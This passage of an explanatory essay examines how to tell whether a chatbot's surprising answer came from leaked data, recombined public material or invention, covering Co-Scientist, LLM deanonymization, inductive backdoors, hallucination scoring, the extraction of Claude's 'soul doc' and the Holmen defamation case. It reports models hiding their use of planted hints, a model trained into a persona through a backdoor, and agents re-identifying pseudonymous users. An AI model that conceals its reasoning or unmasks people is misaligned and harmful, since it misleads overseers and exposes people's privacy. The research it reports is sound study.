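The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London studied cf-PICIs, a family of genetic elements found in the DNA of bacteria that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs travel with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that contains its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A given tail usually fits only one species or even one strain, but the team had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in several species and wanted to know how they got there.

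By 2024 Penadés's team had an answer but had not published it. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Penadés then described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents built on the Gemini model propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, and the first was his team's own. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

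Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that the team published its findings on 19 February 2025, after the test, so the system can't have found them in that publication.

But much of the reasoning was already public. In January 2023 the team had published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which showed that cf-PICIs make their own heads and need only a tail from a phage. They suggested that phages may produce more tails than they use. They also found related cf-PICIs in very different bacteria and gave two possible explanations: the elements can infect an exceptionally broad range of hosts, or they are very old and have evolved separately in each group.

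Biologists also knew that a phage's tail largely determines which bacteria it can infect. An element that needs only a tail, and is found in bacteria that no single kind of tail would fit, may well be using tails from different phages. Co-Scientist ranked essentially this hypothesis first.

The experiments that confirmed the claim were not public. In *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) report that bacteria release cf-PICI heads without tails and these heads can pick up tails from phages of other species. To test this, the team mixed tailless heads from *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with loose tails from phages of *E. coli* and checked which species the resulting particles could infect.

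According to New Scientist, the team had earlier assumed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The magazine suggested that the system may have reached the answer because it missed this apparent limitation. It's also unclear whether the hypothesis was secret. He and colleagues mention it in their introduction right after describing an earlier published study, and it isn't clear from their wording whether that study had already proposed it.

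Accounts of what the system received also differ. The BBC mentions a short prompt. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) lists the research question, the introduction to the scientists' paper and its references. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the version published in Nature, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) mention "only minimal background information". Their earlier preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), which Penadés co-wrote, is the most specific. It describes a one-page background document and two papers, and adds that the system could use all earlier open-access literature. New Scientist reported that the system was given the 2023 paper on stolen tails. Even without being given it, the system could search the literature, and a reference list would have pointed to the paper.

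The question helped too. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) gives it as "How could capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs) spread across bacterial species?" This assumes that the elements do spread between species, which was only one of the two possibilities in the 2023 paper. The people who set the question knew the answer and, like the questioners of Clever Hans, may have revealed more than they intended.

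Suppose a system with this material would rank the right hypothesis first one time in five (an invented figure). Its success would then multiply the odds of secret access by at most five. If the odds that Google had read Penadés's files were 1 to 10,000 beforehand, they would rise to no more than 1 to 2,000. Anyone who still suspected a leak could check the output for details that the public papers don't imply, such as which strains the team had used in its unpublished experiments.

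Penadés came to favour the recombination explanation. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, adding that the system had put the bits together. Doing so is still an achievement, and he and his colleagues write that some of the system's other suggestions opened new lines of research in their laboratories. The popular comparison between two days and ten years is misleading because the team's ten years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was right.

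### Personal facts from ordinary text

People also reveal things about themselves without stating them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), an early study of what language models can infer from text, Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as location, age, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right about 95% of the time. In one example, someone complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne, and the model named the city.

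The correct answers in this study came from people who read the comments and inferred the attributes themselves. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers and excludes attributes they couldn't infer. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 could determine the income of 85% of Reddit users. The result still shows that a chatbot may be able to name a user's city without a location signal, a saved memory or a leaked account record.

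More recent work has gone beyond inferring people's attributes to identifying them. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Tianshi Li (2026) found that widely available models with web search could link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, which in some cases was enough to identify the person.

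In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to re-identify pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News and some of Anthropic's interviewees from those people's writing. The researchers compare this to hours of work by a human investigator. They also tested models on data for which they knew the right answers. For example, they split a person's Reddit history into an earlier and a later profile and checked whether a model could match the two.

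In the best of these tests, the method found 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, meaning that nine out of ten matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that precision. At these rates, 1,000 users who each have a match would yield about 680 correct identifications and 76 wrong ones.

The share of wrong names would probably be higher in ordinary use, because many anonymous writers have no second profile in the collection being searched, and any match the method proposes for them is false. Suppose a chatbot tells Halloran's neighbour that she writes an anonymous blog about the rowing club. If the claim is true, the blog and her public posts may be enough to explain it, without a leak of the blog's account records. If the neighbour hasn't confirmed the claim, it may be one of the wrong identifications.

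### Facts joined during training

Penadés's system could read the relevant papers while it worked, and the models in the Reddit study had the comments in their prompts. It is harder for a model to combine pieces of information that appeared only in its training data, in separate documents.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues investigated whether a model can reconstruct a dangerous fact from hints in other documents after a developer removes the fact from the training data. In one experiment, they further trained a model on statements of the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. When they asked which city the code stood for, the model could answer that it was Paris, without any of the distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It could also use this knowledge to answer further questions about the city.

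In other experiments, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that connected them. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns.

The Paris experiment is a clear case of recombination because the researchers controlled the additional training data. A search of that data would correctly find no sentence identifying the city, yet the model's answer came from the data. But the model had already learned a great deal about Paris, including its location, in its original training, so it had to infer only which city the code meant. This is much easier than reconstructing a removed fact about which the model has no other knowledge.

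Later results show that the form of the hints matters a great deal. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. When the two facts had appeared in separate training documents, models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they could combine the facts if allowed to write out the steps. A later version of the study found that models could sometimes answer immediately when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training.

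Halloran's birthday is a chain of this kind. One page connects her to the bridge, and another connects the bridge to a date. If a chatbot saw each page only in training and gives the date without intermediate reasoning, these results make recombination less likely. They are much weaker evidence if the product lets the model reason before it answers, as many now do, or if the model found the pages in a web search. The distances to Paris were different because many separate hints all pointed to one city, so the model didn't have to follow a chain from one isolated fact to another.

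Many weak hints together can also have effects that nobody would expect from any one of them. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. None of the details identifies him on its own, but the trained model took on his persona. Searching the training examples for his name would have missed the connection.

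### Solutions that were already in print

Penadés briefly suspected a leak, although public material was enough to explain the answer. People can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a model with a discovery that somebody has already published.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the more than a thousand mathematical problems Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this a serious misrepresentation. His site marked a problem "open" if he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the announcement.

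The "open" label meant that a search had failed, much like the user's hour of looking for Halloran's birthday. Bloom knows the subject far better than that user knows Halloran, but old results can be in obscure journals, use different terminology, or appear as a remark in a paper about something else. GPT-5 was useful because it found papers that an expert had missed. It retrieved the solutions without needing to recombine anything.

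Models have since also proved new theorems. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less autonomously. After the October episode, people had good reason to search the literature carefully, and they found similar results with similar proofs but not the solution itself. A computer program had also checked the proof, so people could tell it was correct without knowing where the ideas came from.

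A true mathematical statement that appears in no source therefore need not be a leak, even if a mathematician somewhere has an unpublished proof of it. The definitions and earlier theorems are public, and a sufficiently capable model can derive the result from them. As models improve, q rises for problems of this kind, and a correct answer becomes weaker evidence that the model has seen someone's private notes. Better reasoning doesn't help a model work out a random membership number, because no public material implies it. Halloran's birthday is in between, since a model can infer it only if someone has published the right clues.

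### An unannounced product

Recombination is harder to judge when the clues are only suggestive and the conclusion is a company's secret. Suppose a company that makes bicycle computers advertises for an engineer who knows heart-rate sensors, a specialist in getting medical devices approved, and a designer with experience in jewellery. In March a user asks a chatbot what the company will launch next, and the chatbot says it will be a ring that monitors the wearer's heart. In June the company announces that product. No page had mentioned a ring before the announcement, and all the staff had signed confidentiality agreements.

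The company may well suspect that an employee pasted the plans into a chatbot, even though it published the clues itself. The plan was confidential only in the sense that the company had not announced it. No single advertisement reveals the ring, but the three together make it a reasonable guess. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* counts both undrawn conclusions and the cumulative evidence of weak clues as forms of undiscovered public knowledge.

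The company can estimate how reasonable the chatbot's answer was by showing the advertisements to ten people who haven't heard of the ring and asking them what the product will be. If three say a ring, q is roughly 0.3, and the chatbot's answer raises the odds that it had access to the plans by a factor of at most 3.3. If the prior odds of access were 1 to 500 (an invented figure), they would rise to 1 to 150 at most.

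The readers must see every advertisement that was online in March. If the company had sixty and someone who knows about the ring shows the readers only the three that fit, the test will greatly overstate q. The dates also matter, because advertisements that appeared after the training data ended could have reached the model only through a web search or the user.

Details that the advertisements don't support are much more informative. Suppose the chatbot also said the ring would be called Tern, although about a thousand names would have been equally plausible. The chance of getting both the product and the name from the advertisements is then 0.3 in 1,000, and the same prior odds become as much as 6.7 to 1 in favour of some other source. That source might still be public, because companies often register a trademark before they announce a product, and an ordinary web search can miss the registration.

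The company should also ask a second group of ten people who see only a list of its existing products. If three of them also guess a ring, perhaps because several competitors have just launched one, the advertisements did not help people guess, and the chatbot may have guessed it without them too.

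## Confabulation: invented details and invented sources

If the chatbot had called the ring Heron instead of Tern, nobody would have suspected a leak. Language models often produce names, dates and titles that nothing in their training data or the context supports, and people rarely remember the wrong ones. An exact answer is therefore weaker evidence of what a model had access to than it seems.

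### Why models guess

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). None gave the right title or year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles and placed the work at Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007.

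The titles are believable because dissertation titles follow patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess a person's birthday if its training data doesn't contain or imply it. Kalai and colleagues show that such errors would occur even if every statement in the training data were true. They argue that a model that can't distinguish a person's real birthday from the 364 wrong ones will also produce wrong ones. Roughly, the share of false statements it produces is at least twice the share it would misclassify in an even mix of true and false statements.

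They also connect the errors to facts that appear only once in the training data. Suppose the data gives the birthdays of 100 people, 20 of them only once. By their rule of thumb, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, though not necessarily those of the 20 people. Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the data leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher's notebook is full of species she has seen only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen at all.

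The formal theorem counts mentions instead of people. If each of the other 80 birthdays appeared ten times, there would be 820 mentions, and the 20 single ones would make up only 2.4% of them. But that figure applies when questions mostly concern the people mentioned most often, and a question about Ines Halloran is much more likely to concern a gap in the model's knowledge. The theorem also subtracts an allowance for chance, which is about four percentage points for ten million training examples but so large for a few hundred that the theorem guarantees nothing.

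The result applies to base models whose probabilities match how often they are right. A chatbot could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and companies train chatbots to do so. Kalai and colleagues think chatbots still guess partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 3,650 birthday questions, a model that always guessed would score about ten points, while one that always said "I don't know" would score zero. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

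They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing a birthday loses almost nine points on average.

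The usual scoring also favours exact guesses. On a question that asks for a date, "sometime in autumn" gets no credit, but "September 30" might. A chatbot may therefore give an exact date for Halloran's birthday whether it memorized the date or guessed it, so the exactness is hardly evidence either way.

### False statements and unsupported statements

Kalai and colleagues count only falsehoods as hallucinations. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, use the other definition, lack of support in the training data, and explicitly include correct claims. The two definitions differ on two kinds of case:

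| | Training data or context supports it | Nothing supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Not a hallucination | Hallucination only under the second definition |
| **False** | Hallucination only under the first definition | Hallucination under both |

If the rowing club's newsletter misprinted Halloran's birthday as 8 November and a chatbot repeated the error, its answer would be a hallucination only under the first definition, while a lucky guess would count as a hallucination only under the second.

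Someone who says "it can't be a hallucination, because it's true" is relying on the first definition. Halloran's confirmation of the date rules out the bottom row of the table, but it can't settle which column the answer belongs in, which is what the user wants to know. For the same reason, a published hallucination rate that counts only false statements leaves out lucky guesses.

The second definition is harder to apply because it requires knowing what the model was trained on. Ramesh and colleagues used GPT-J, whose original training data is public and ends in 2020, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles written after that. They then had it write articles on the same topics and used software to check each claim against the original article. The software's results agreed only weakly to moderately with human readers' judgments of whether the source supported a claim, so the exact percentages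 are uncertain.

The main finding is that models trained with differential privacy made more false claims, rather than leaving out the rare facts they failed to learn. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single document can influence the model much. On topics related to AI, the original articles supported an average of 37.7% of the claims from the ordinary model and 31.6% of those from the model with the strictest privacy setting. VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy from the start, scored 43.2% on these topics, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary Google model of similar size.

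This counts against the idea that a model must have had some information about Halloran to give a date, since a model that fails to learn a fact may produce a substitute. But the models studied were small, and the researchers did not train them to decline questions, as companies do with chatbots.

### When a name is familiar

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) helps explain why a chatbot sometimes answers a question instead of declining it. It describes a circuit, or set of connected internal features, that by default makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say it doesn't have enough information to answer. If the question is about someone the model recognizes, features that represent known people or things suppress this circuit, and the model answers.

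Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the model's features for known answers, it answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. Nothing else had changed, so these features can cause an invented answer.

The circuit can also misfire without any interference. If a model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the name alone may suppress the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. For example, when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher.

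Halloran's name might appear in a hundred lists of race results, none of which gives her birthday. The model could then recognize her name and answer with an invented date. The user can test this by asking for the birthdays of several made-up people. If the chatbot declines every time but answers for Halloran, it probably recognizes her name. That makes it more likely that the training data contained something about her, but the same pattern would be expected whether the model had memorized her birthday or invented it.

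Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The circuit is therefore a partial explanation of how one older model works, and other chatbots may work differently.

### True details beside an invented crime

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT who he was. The digital rights group noyb (2025) quotes the answer in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said he had been convicted of murdering them and of attempting to murder his third son, and sentenced to 21 years in prison.

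Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to a real one. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), Holmen says he is most afraid that people will believe the answer, because some think there is "no smoke without fire".

A reporter who gets the number of a man's sons right has probably looked into his life, so correct details in a newspaper story are some evidence for the rest. But a language model can take a town from one source, guess the number of children and invent a crime, all in the same paragraph. A correct town makes the crime more likely only if both came from the same source. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that linked Holmen's name to a murder.

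Nobody has established where the true details came from, and the invented crime doesn't show that they were guesses. Holmen had already asked about his brother and had other exchanges in the same chat. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb acknowledges that his earlier searches could have influenced the answer. If he had mentioned his sons or Trondheim, that would be enough to explain those details. Outsiders can't check, because noyb released a screenshot of the answer but not the whole conversation.

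noyb says that ChatGPT's memory function was off and that other accounts could produce the same answer, which would make Holmen's own messages a less likely source. But noyb hasn't shared evidence that other accounts could produce the answer, and The Decoder couldn't reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

Guessing could explain some of the matches. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is a natural guess for a Norwegian's home town. The age gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because brothers are often about three years apart and there are three gaps to compare among three sons. The number of sons is harder to explain by guessing.

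ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb says the chatbot has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. We would therefore learn little about the original answer by testing it again. In November 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending before Ireland's data protection regulator.

Anyone investigating a similar answer should check each claim separately. If a chatbot gives Halloran's correct birthday and adds that she won a regional title in 2019, her confirmation of the birthday is no reason to believe that she won the title.

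### Asking the model how it knew

People who get a surprising answer from a chatbot often ask where it came from. The WhatsApp assistant that gave out James Gray's number offered several incompatible explanations, but even a consistent explanation would have been weak evidence of the number's source.

The Verge's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a Verge staff member it had watched its own developers through their laptop webcams and seen them flirting and complaining about their bosses. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) notes that the chatbot almost certainly couldn't do this.

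Tangermann reports in *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams* that the chatbot made this claim after being asked for a "juicy story". The Verge points out that such models train on plenty of science fiction about rogue AI and tend to follow a user's lead. The chatbot described employees flirting and complaining about their bosses, but those details would fit almost any office, so they are not evidence that it had watched Microsoft's. It was also unreliable about simpler facts, insisting to some users in February 2023 that the year was 2022.

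A model can also be wrong about its own workings when nobody has asked it to make something up. Claude correctly added 36 and 59, and when Anthropic's researchers asked how, it described the school method of carrying the 1. But the researchers found that the model had used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing it.

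In the same way, a chatbot may say it read Halloran's birthday in a newsletter because people typically explain such knowledge that way. The model has no record of its sources. At best, it may have memorized the newsletter's name together with the birthday.

Researchers disagree about how much models can report about their own processing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. On the favourable side, *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can, which suggests that they use information an outside observer doesn't have.

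Other favourable evidence comes from concept injection, in which researchers add the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and see whether the model reports anything unusual. Lindsey, who introduced the test, argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that a correct self-description is not enough. A model may say it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because its developer trained it to. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) addresses this objection by changing a model's internal activity while leaving the visible text the same. The model's reports changed too, so they depended on its internal activity.

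*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such reports may show only that a model detects something unusual, not that it monitors its own internal states. The paper also criticizes an experiment, similar to Halloran's case, in which models predicted whether they would rely on knowledge from training or on the context. The models may have made these predictions from the input alone. If the user has uploaded a guest list with Halloran's birthday on it, anyone who reads the list can predict that the model will take the date from it.

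The survey also reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Participants in classic psychology experiments similarly gave confident but wrong reasons for their choices. A chatbot might therefore take Halloran's birthday from a saved note and never mention the note. Suppose, for illustration, that it mentions a note 30% of the time when it uses one. If there was a 50% chance that it used a note, the fact that it didn't mention one lowers that chance only to about 41%.

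Even the favourable results concern what a model is doing as it answers, whereas the user is asking about what happened in training. A model that could reliably distinguish remembering from guessing would be useful, but it still might not be able to identify the document. Researchers could test how strongly a chatbot's "I remember this" indicates memorization by asking a model with public training data about many facts whose origin they know. If the model said this for 80% of memorized facts and 60% of correct guesses (also invented figures), the statement would raise the odds that a fact was memorized from even to only 4 to 3.

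A source a chatbot names is still worth looking up. If the chatbot says the date comes from the rowing club's spring 2014 newsletter, and that issue gives 9 November, the user has found a public source, whether or not the model learned the date there. If the club published no newsletter that spring, the chatbot invented the source, though the date may have come from another page.

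## What it shows when a model repeats the same answer

If a chatbot gives 9 November for Ines Halloran ten times out of ten, the user may well think that the date can't be a guess, as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday were. The user's reasoning is that made-up dates would vary, so an answer that stays the same must be a memory.

### Resampling and semantic entropy

Resampling means asking the same question many times in fresh conversations and comparing the answers. If the user asks again in the same conversation, the first answer is still in the context and the model can copy it. Saved notes and web search should also be off, because the model can copy answers from them too.

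The comparison should ignore differences in wording, such as "9 November" and "November 9th". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a measure that does this:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten for most of their tests.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model can judge this.
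3. Estimate each group's probability from the probabilities the model gave to its answers or, if these aren't available, from the number of answers in it.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group.

If all ten answers are 9 November, they form one group with a probability of 1, and H is 0. If the ten answers are ten different dates, each group has a probability of 0.1, and H is ln 10, about 2.3. If seven answers are 9 November and the other three are three different dates, H is about 0.94.

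Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average at predicting which answers were wrong, meaning it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time. Ordinary entropy, which counts every wording as a different answer, scored 0.691. But these tests checked whether answers were correct, not whether the model had memorized them. A model could repeat a date it worked out from two news pages as consistently as one it had memorized.

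The software that groups answers can also make mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The software counted these as different answers and treated the model as uncertain.

A model that is guessing may still repeat one date without having any basis for it. If it does this for one person in five, ten identical answers are only about five times as likely from a memory as from a guess. The evidence would be overwhelming if a guessing model instead picked a new date each time, with every day equally likely, because the probability that the next nine answers all matched the first would be (1/365)^9, or about one in 10^23.

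The temperature setting, which most chatbot users can't see, also affects how often a model repeats an answer. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose each date is a single token, and a model gives 9 November a probability of 40% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 dates. At a temperature of 1, it will give 9 November ten times in a row about once in 10,000 attempts. At 0.5, the date's probability rises to 99.4%, and the chance of getting it ten times in a row is 94%. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so even an invented answer will generally repeat.

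### When the answer doesn't come back

Sometimes a user gets a striking answer once and never again. If the model gives the answer at rate r, the probability of not seeing it in n more tries is (1 − r)^n. This probability is 5% when r is about 3/n, so if the answer doesn't reappear in those tries, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If a model never answers 9 November in 100 tries, the upper limit on how often it gives that date is about 3%. For ten tries, the approximation gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%, so the model might still give the date a quarter of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tries without the date. These limits apply only to the model and settings tested.

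The same calculation works for an answer that always appears. If all ten tries give 9 November, we can say with 95% confidence that the model gives that date at least 74% of the time. The answer that prompted the test shouldn't count as one of the ten, because the user chose to test that date after seeing it.

### The document from Claude's training

The best-known case of a repeated answer that turned out to be memorized is from November 2025, when Richard Weiss was extracting the system message, or hidden instructions, of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the day of its release. Willison (2025) quotes his account in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*. Weiss was used to Claude models inventing parts of their system messages, but this model's output sometimes included a section called "soul_overview", which struck him as unusually specific. He regenerated the response ten times and saw only one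 difference, a dropped parenthetical.

Weiss then used several instances of Claude to reconstruct a text of about 14,000 tokens. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, the text covers the model's ethics, its priorities when instructions conflict, and how it should regard itself.

The ten regenerations were much stronger evidence than ten identical birthdays because the text was so much longer. For a 1,000-token passage to come out the same even half the time, its tokens need an average probability of about 99.93%. At an average of 95%, the chance of reproducing it is about one in 2 × 10^22. A model improvising a document would be very unlikely to be this consistent unless the temperature was at or near zero.

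The regenerations couldn't show where the text came from. Weiss was regenerating one response, so all ten versions followed the same conversation, and anything in the context could have influenced them all. The model would have repeated a document in its system message just as consistently. The text's length counts against that explanation, because by Willison's figures, Anthropic's published system message for Opus 4.5 is roughly 3,500 tokens, far too short to contain it. The text could still have come from unpublished instructions.

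Gizmodo reported that users on Reddit also got Claude to produce parts of the document. This made it less likely that the text came from Weiss's own files, saved notes or conversation. It didn't show that the document was real, because a model could repeat the same invented text to everyone who asked. People who had read Weiss's text could also have included some of it in their questions.

On 2 December, Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said people at Anthropic had come to call it the "soul doc", which would explain the section's odd name. Her statement established where the text came from, which no number of regenerations could have done. She also said the extracted text was not always completely accurate, though most of it was "pretty faithful" to the original. So text that is nearly identical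 in ten regenerations can still contain errors.

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which has more than 35,000 tokens and is about two and a half times as long as Weiss's text. If a distinctive sentence is in both, it is almost certainly genuine, because the model produced it before the constitution was public. A sentence that is only in Weiss's text is harder to judge. The model may have got it wrong, or Anthropic may have cut it, since Askell said in December that the document was still changing. The published constitution also covers Anthropic's mainline models in general. A proper check would require the version that Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5.

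### Wrong answers that stay the same

Weiss's inference from repetition was correct, but the argument's first premise, that invented answers vary, is often false. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models of different sizes trivia and science questions. When a model's most probable answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models grow, a larger share of their mistakes will pass a test based on repetition.

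In tests on four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 at telling self-consistent errors from right answers, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores are expected, since an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero by definition. The tests also used a sampling temperature of 0.5, which makes identical answers more common than at 1. Some of the errors may be false statements that the model memorized from its training data and reproduced accurately.

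Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work. The researchers use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. Ten identical answers therefore show only that the model isn't confabulating in this narrow sense, and it could still have invented the date.

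Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word in almost the opposite way, for a confident error that no rephrasing of the question corrects, even if the wrong answers vary. If some rephrasing does produce the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model that answers every rephrasing wrongly probably lacks the relevant fact or can't access it.

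They found about ten paraphrases are enough to classify most errors reliably. Halloran's user should therefore vary the question as well as repeat it, for example by asking when she was born or when her friends should send a birthday card. If the date changes with the wording, the ten identical answers showed only how the model responds to one wording of the question.

Inventions can also become more stable over a long answer. Once a model has written a false statement, it continues from text that includes that statement. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, false claims directly after another false claim had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first false claim in the series. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. If a chatbot invents a regional title for Halloran,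 it may then name the same boat each time someone regenerates the next sentence.

### Models that memorize their own inventions

Training can also make a model repeat an invented claim more consistently. Many developers train models to write out their reasoning before answering. They score the final answer and, if it is right, adjust the weights to make the whole response more probable, including the reasoning. For example, a model may correctly answer "Mount Everest" after claiming in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona. The training then reinforces the false claim along with the right answer.

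In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) measured this effect in six open models. They trained each model on 3,609 questions about general knowledge and, separately, on 3,609 about a collection of articles and short books. They took false statements from the reasoning in responses with correct final answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the model's own statement and three plausible alternatives as the options. They compared how often the model chose its own statement before and after the training step that rewarded it. As a control, they did the same with false statements the model had made about questions it never trained on.

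The models chose their own false statements 4.83 percentage points more often after training had rewarded them, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for the control statements. It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the false statement later in its reasoning. When "None of the above" was an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. The effect persisted through a second round of training.

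An increase of 4.83 points means a model picks about five more of every 100 such statements. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that picking a statement from a list doesn't mean the model would produce it unprompted, although they found that the statements' probabilities also rose. So the study doesn't show that this kind of training makes a chatbot repeat an invention ten times out of ten. Such training is also unlikely to explain Halloran's birthday, because few training questions would lead a model to write about her.

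But the result is a problem for the argument from repetition even when the model is remembering its answer, because it can be remembering something it made up during training. A search of every web page and book the developer collected would then find no source, and a user could easily take this as proof that the model had learned the fact from a secret document.

### The same invention for many users

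People who get a surprising answer from a model often go online to ask whether anyone else has had it. Dozens of matching reports don't confirm the answer, because models also repeat details they make up. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple requests such as "Write a story." They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

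If 1,000 people asked these models for a story, about 265 would get one with a character named Elias. Someone who didn't know this might think Elias was a real person or a message from the model, especially after finding a forum full of people whose stories also included him.

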